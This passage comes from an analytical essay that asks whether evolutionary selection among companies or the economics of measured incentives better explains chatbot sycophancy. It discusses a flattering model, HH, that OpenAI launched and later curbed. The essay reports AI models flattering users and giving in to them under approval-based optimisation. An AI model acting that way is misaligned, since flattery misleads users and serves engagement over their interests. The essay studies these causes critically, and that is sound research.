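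The two sides also disagree about who does the selecting. Müller and his co-authors write that "even if firms select for docility, downstream platforms may select for engagement". Boudry accepts this but regards such platforms as more breeders, like tobacco companies that design cigarettes to be addictive. Whether platforms count as breeders makes little difference to a user who receives the flattery, but it matters more for policy, because a regulator can fine a tobacco company or a platform but not a program that copies itself without an owner.

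Boudry also quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who observes that selection in machine learning "operates on parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems struggling to survive. This describes training well. User tests do compare whole models, but HH had nothing at stake in the result, and its flattery would have won votes whether or not it had goals of its own.

Developers have less control over a model once its weights are published. If OpenAI released GPT-4o's weights, as some campaigners have asked, users could keep running copies even if OpenAI considered the model too risky. Neither a launch review nor damage to OpenAI's reputation would stop them. People would still choose which copies to run, so this would not be the ecosystem that Müller and his co-authors fear.

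### Who bears the harm?

Cancer harms the body that contains it, but flattery may benefit the company that sells it while harming the user, the user's family or a friend who never gets an apology. In such a case the company shares in the gains, so it is more like a polluting factory than a body with cancer.

The entertainment company in the earlier example shows when this objection succeeds. Flattery adds £10 million to its profit in each period and is expected to cost it £4.5 million in lost reputation. Even if users lose £50 million, the company gains by continuing, so selection at both levels favours flattery. If lawsuits add an expected £6 million to the company's costs, its total expected loss from flattery rises to £10.5 million and it does better to stop. The law then creates the conflict between levels that the biological description assumes.

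Boudry and Friederich's example of aviation shows how a market can align these interests. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and costly legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Airlines compete partly on safety because passengers fear crashes and can find out about them. Boudry and Friederich's optimism depends on such conditions, including regulation and liability. The harm from flattering advice about a quarrel is harder to see, so customers are less likely to exert the pressure that made flying safer.

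The biological description still fits poorly if we choose a larger unit, with society as the organism, a flattering company as the cheating cell, and a regulator as part of the immune system. The harm then falls inside the unit, but societies rarely compete and reproduce in a way that would select for good chatbot regulation. Regulators act because voters, officials and injured people want them to, and political science explains that better than evolution does.

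### An explanation from economics

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a theory that explains much of the same behaviour without groups of competitors. An employer wants an employee to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. A strong reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. For example, if a school pays teachers for test scores, they may put less effort into teaching curiosity or clear writing.

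Suppose a team has 100 days to improve a chatbot. It spends *x* days making replies pleasant and *y* days making them trustworthy, and the product's long-run value is the square root of *x* times *y*. An even split gives a value of 50, and an 80–20 split gives 40. Spending all 100 days on pleasantness gives zero, because nobody can use a chatbot they cannot trust at all.

Suppose the company can measure approval but not trustworthiness, and the team is equally willing to do either kind of work. Any bonus for approval, however small, makes the team spend all 100 days on approval. With a fixed salary, the team has no financial reason to favor approval and can follow a request to divide its time evenly. Holmström and Milgrom showed that paying no bonus can be the employer's best choice even when one of the tasks is easy to measure. Real employees also care about their work and reputation, so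 the effect would usually be less extreme.

A related problem is that a company may care about users' trust over several years but test a model for only two weeks. Suppose one candidate raises return visits by 2% both in the test and over the next year, and another raises them by 4% in the test but lowers them by 1% over the year. The company launches the second, although it would have preferred the first.

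Testing many candidates makes such errors more likely, because the winner is often the one whose score most exaggerates its value. If half the variation in test scores comes from effects that do not last, about half of the winner's lead will disappear on average.

These two ideas explain why OpenAI launched HH, since it could measure votes and return visits but had no measure of sycophancy. The explanation doesn't require a rival company, inheritance or conflict between levels.

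The theory also fits what followed. OpenAI promised to block launches based on testers' impressions, which reduced the weight of the measured result, much as Holmström and Milgrom would recommend. It also promised to value long-term satisfaction, which addressed the problem of time. Its later goal of raising daily users by 5% again strengthened the reward for something measurable, just as the company was trying to make ChatGPT friendlier. Competition from Google helps explain why OpenAI set that goal, but the theory can treat that competition as one more pressure on a single company.

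### Where the two explanations differ

Foresight can replace selection among companies almost entirely. In the two-company example, flattery's bonus *b* was 0.1, and with flattery at 55% in one company and 45% in the other, competition reduced it only if the penalty *c* exceeded 10. A manager who controls the whole company can compare its current level of flattery with one it has never tried. With *c* at 0.3, the company at 55% has an average fitness of 0.89, which would rise to 1 if it removed all flattery. The manager therefore has a reason to remove it whenever *c* exceeds 0.1, even if every rival flatters equally.

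But the manager has to know *c*. User tests reveal the bonus quickly, while the penalty may appear only after a scandal or years of lost trust. Companies can learn about the penalty from rivals that behave differently, as other developers did from OpenAI's embarrassment over HH. If every chatbot flattered to the same degree, nobody would have seen how customers respond to a franker one. The penalty would also be smaller, because customers who disliked the flattery would have no better alternative.

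The levels account mainly adds differences among companies. It also draws attention to traits that spread as by-products, such as OLMo-3's tendency to give in. Holmström and Milgrom's theory deals with effort that people divert towards a reward, so it does not naturally cover a trait that nobody rewarded.

The accounts make different predictions in several situations:

| Situation | If managers respond to what they measure | If selection among companies does the work |
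|---|---|---|
| A company without rivals gains a reliable measure of long-run harm to its profits | Flattery falls | No change |
| All companies flatter equally, and each learns that frankness would pay | Flattery falls | Almost no change |
| Companies differ widely but keep their old measures of success | Little change within each company | Flattery falls overall if franker companies grow enough |
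| Companies copy one another's recipes but keep their old measures | No consistent effect | Selection against flattery weakens |

Policing belongs mostly in the middle column. A manager who blocks a popular variant for fear of a scandal is responding to an expected loss, and an economist could describe the decision without mentioning levels of selection. "Policing" is a convenient name for this, but the resemblance to worker bees explains little about how the manager decided.

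Researchers could measure how much each process contributes. Suppose one company handles 60% of chats and flatters in 20% of them, while its rival handles 40% and flatters in 8%. The overall rate is 15.2%. A year later, each handles half the chats, and the first company's rate has fallen to 16% while its rival's is still 8%. The overall rate is now 12%. The movement of customers accounts for 1.2 percentage points of the 3.2-point fall, and the change inside the first company accounts for the other 2.

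In OpenAI's case, the known reductions came from changes inside the company, with no large movement of customers beforehand, which favours the economic account. Customers moving to Anthropic in 2026 could still have reduced flattery, if its models flattered less than those they replaced. But the businesses that drove Anthropic's growth wanted help with code, so in a calculation like this one, the reduction would count as an effect of competition even if no customer had left because of flattery.
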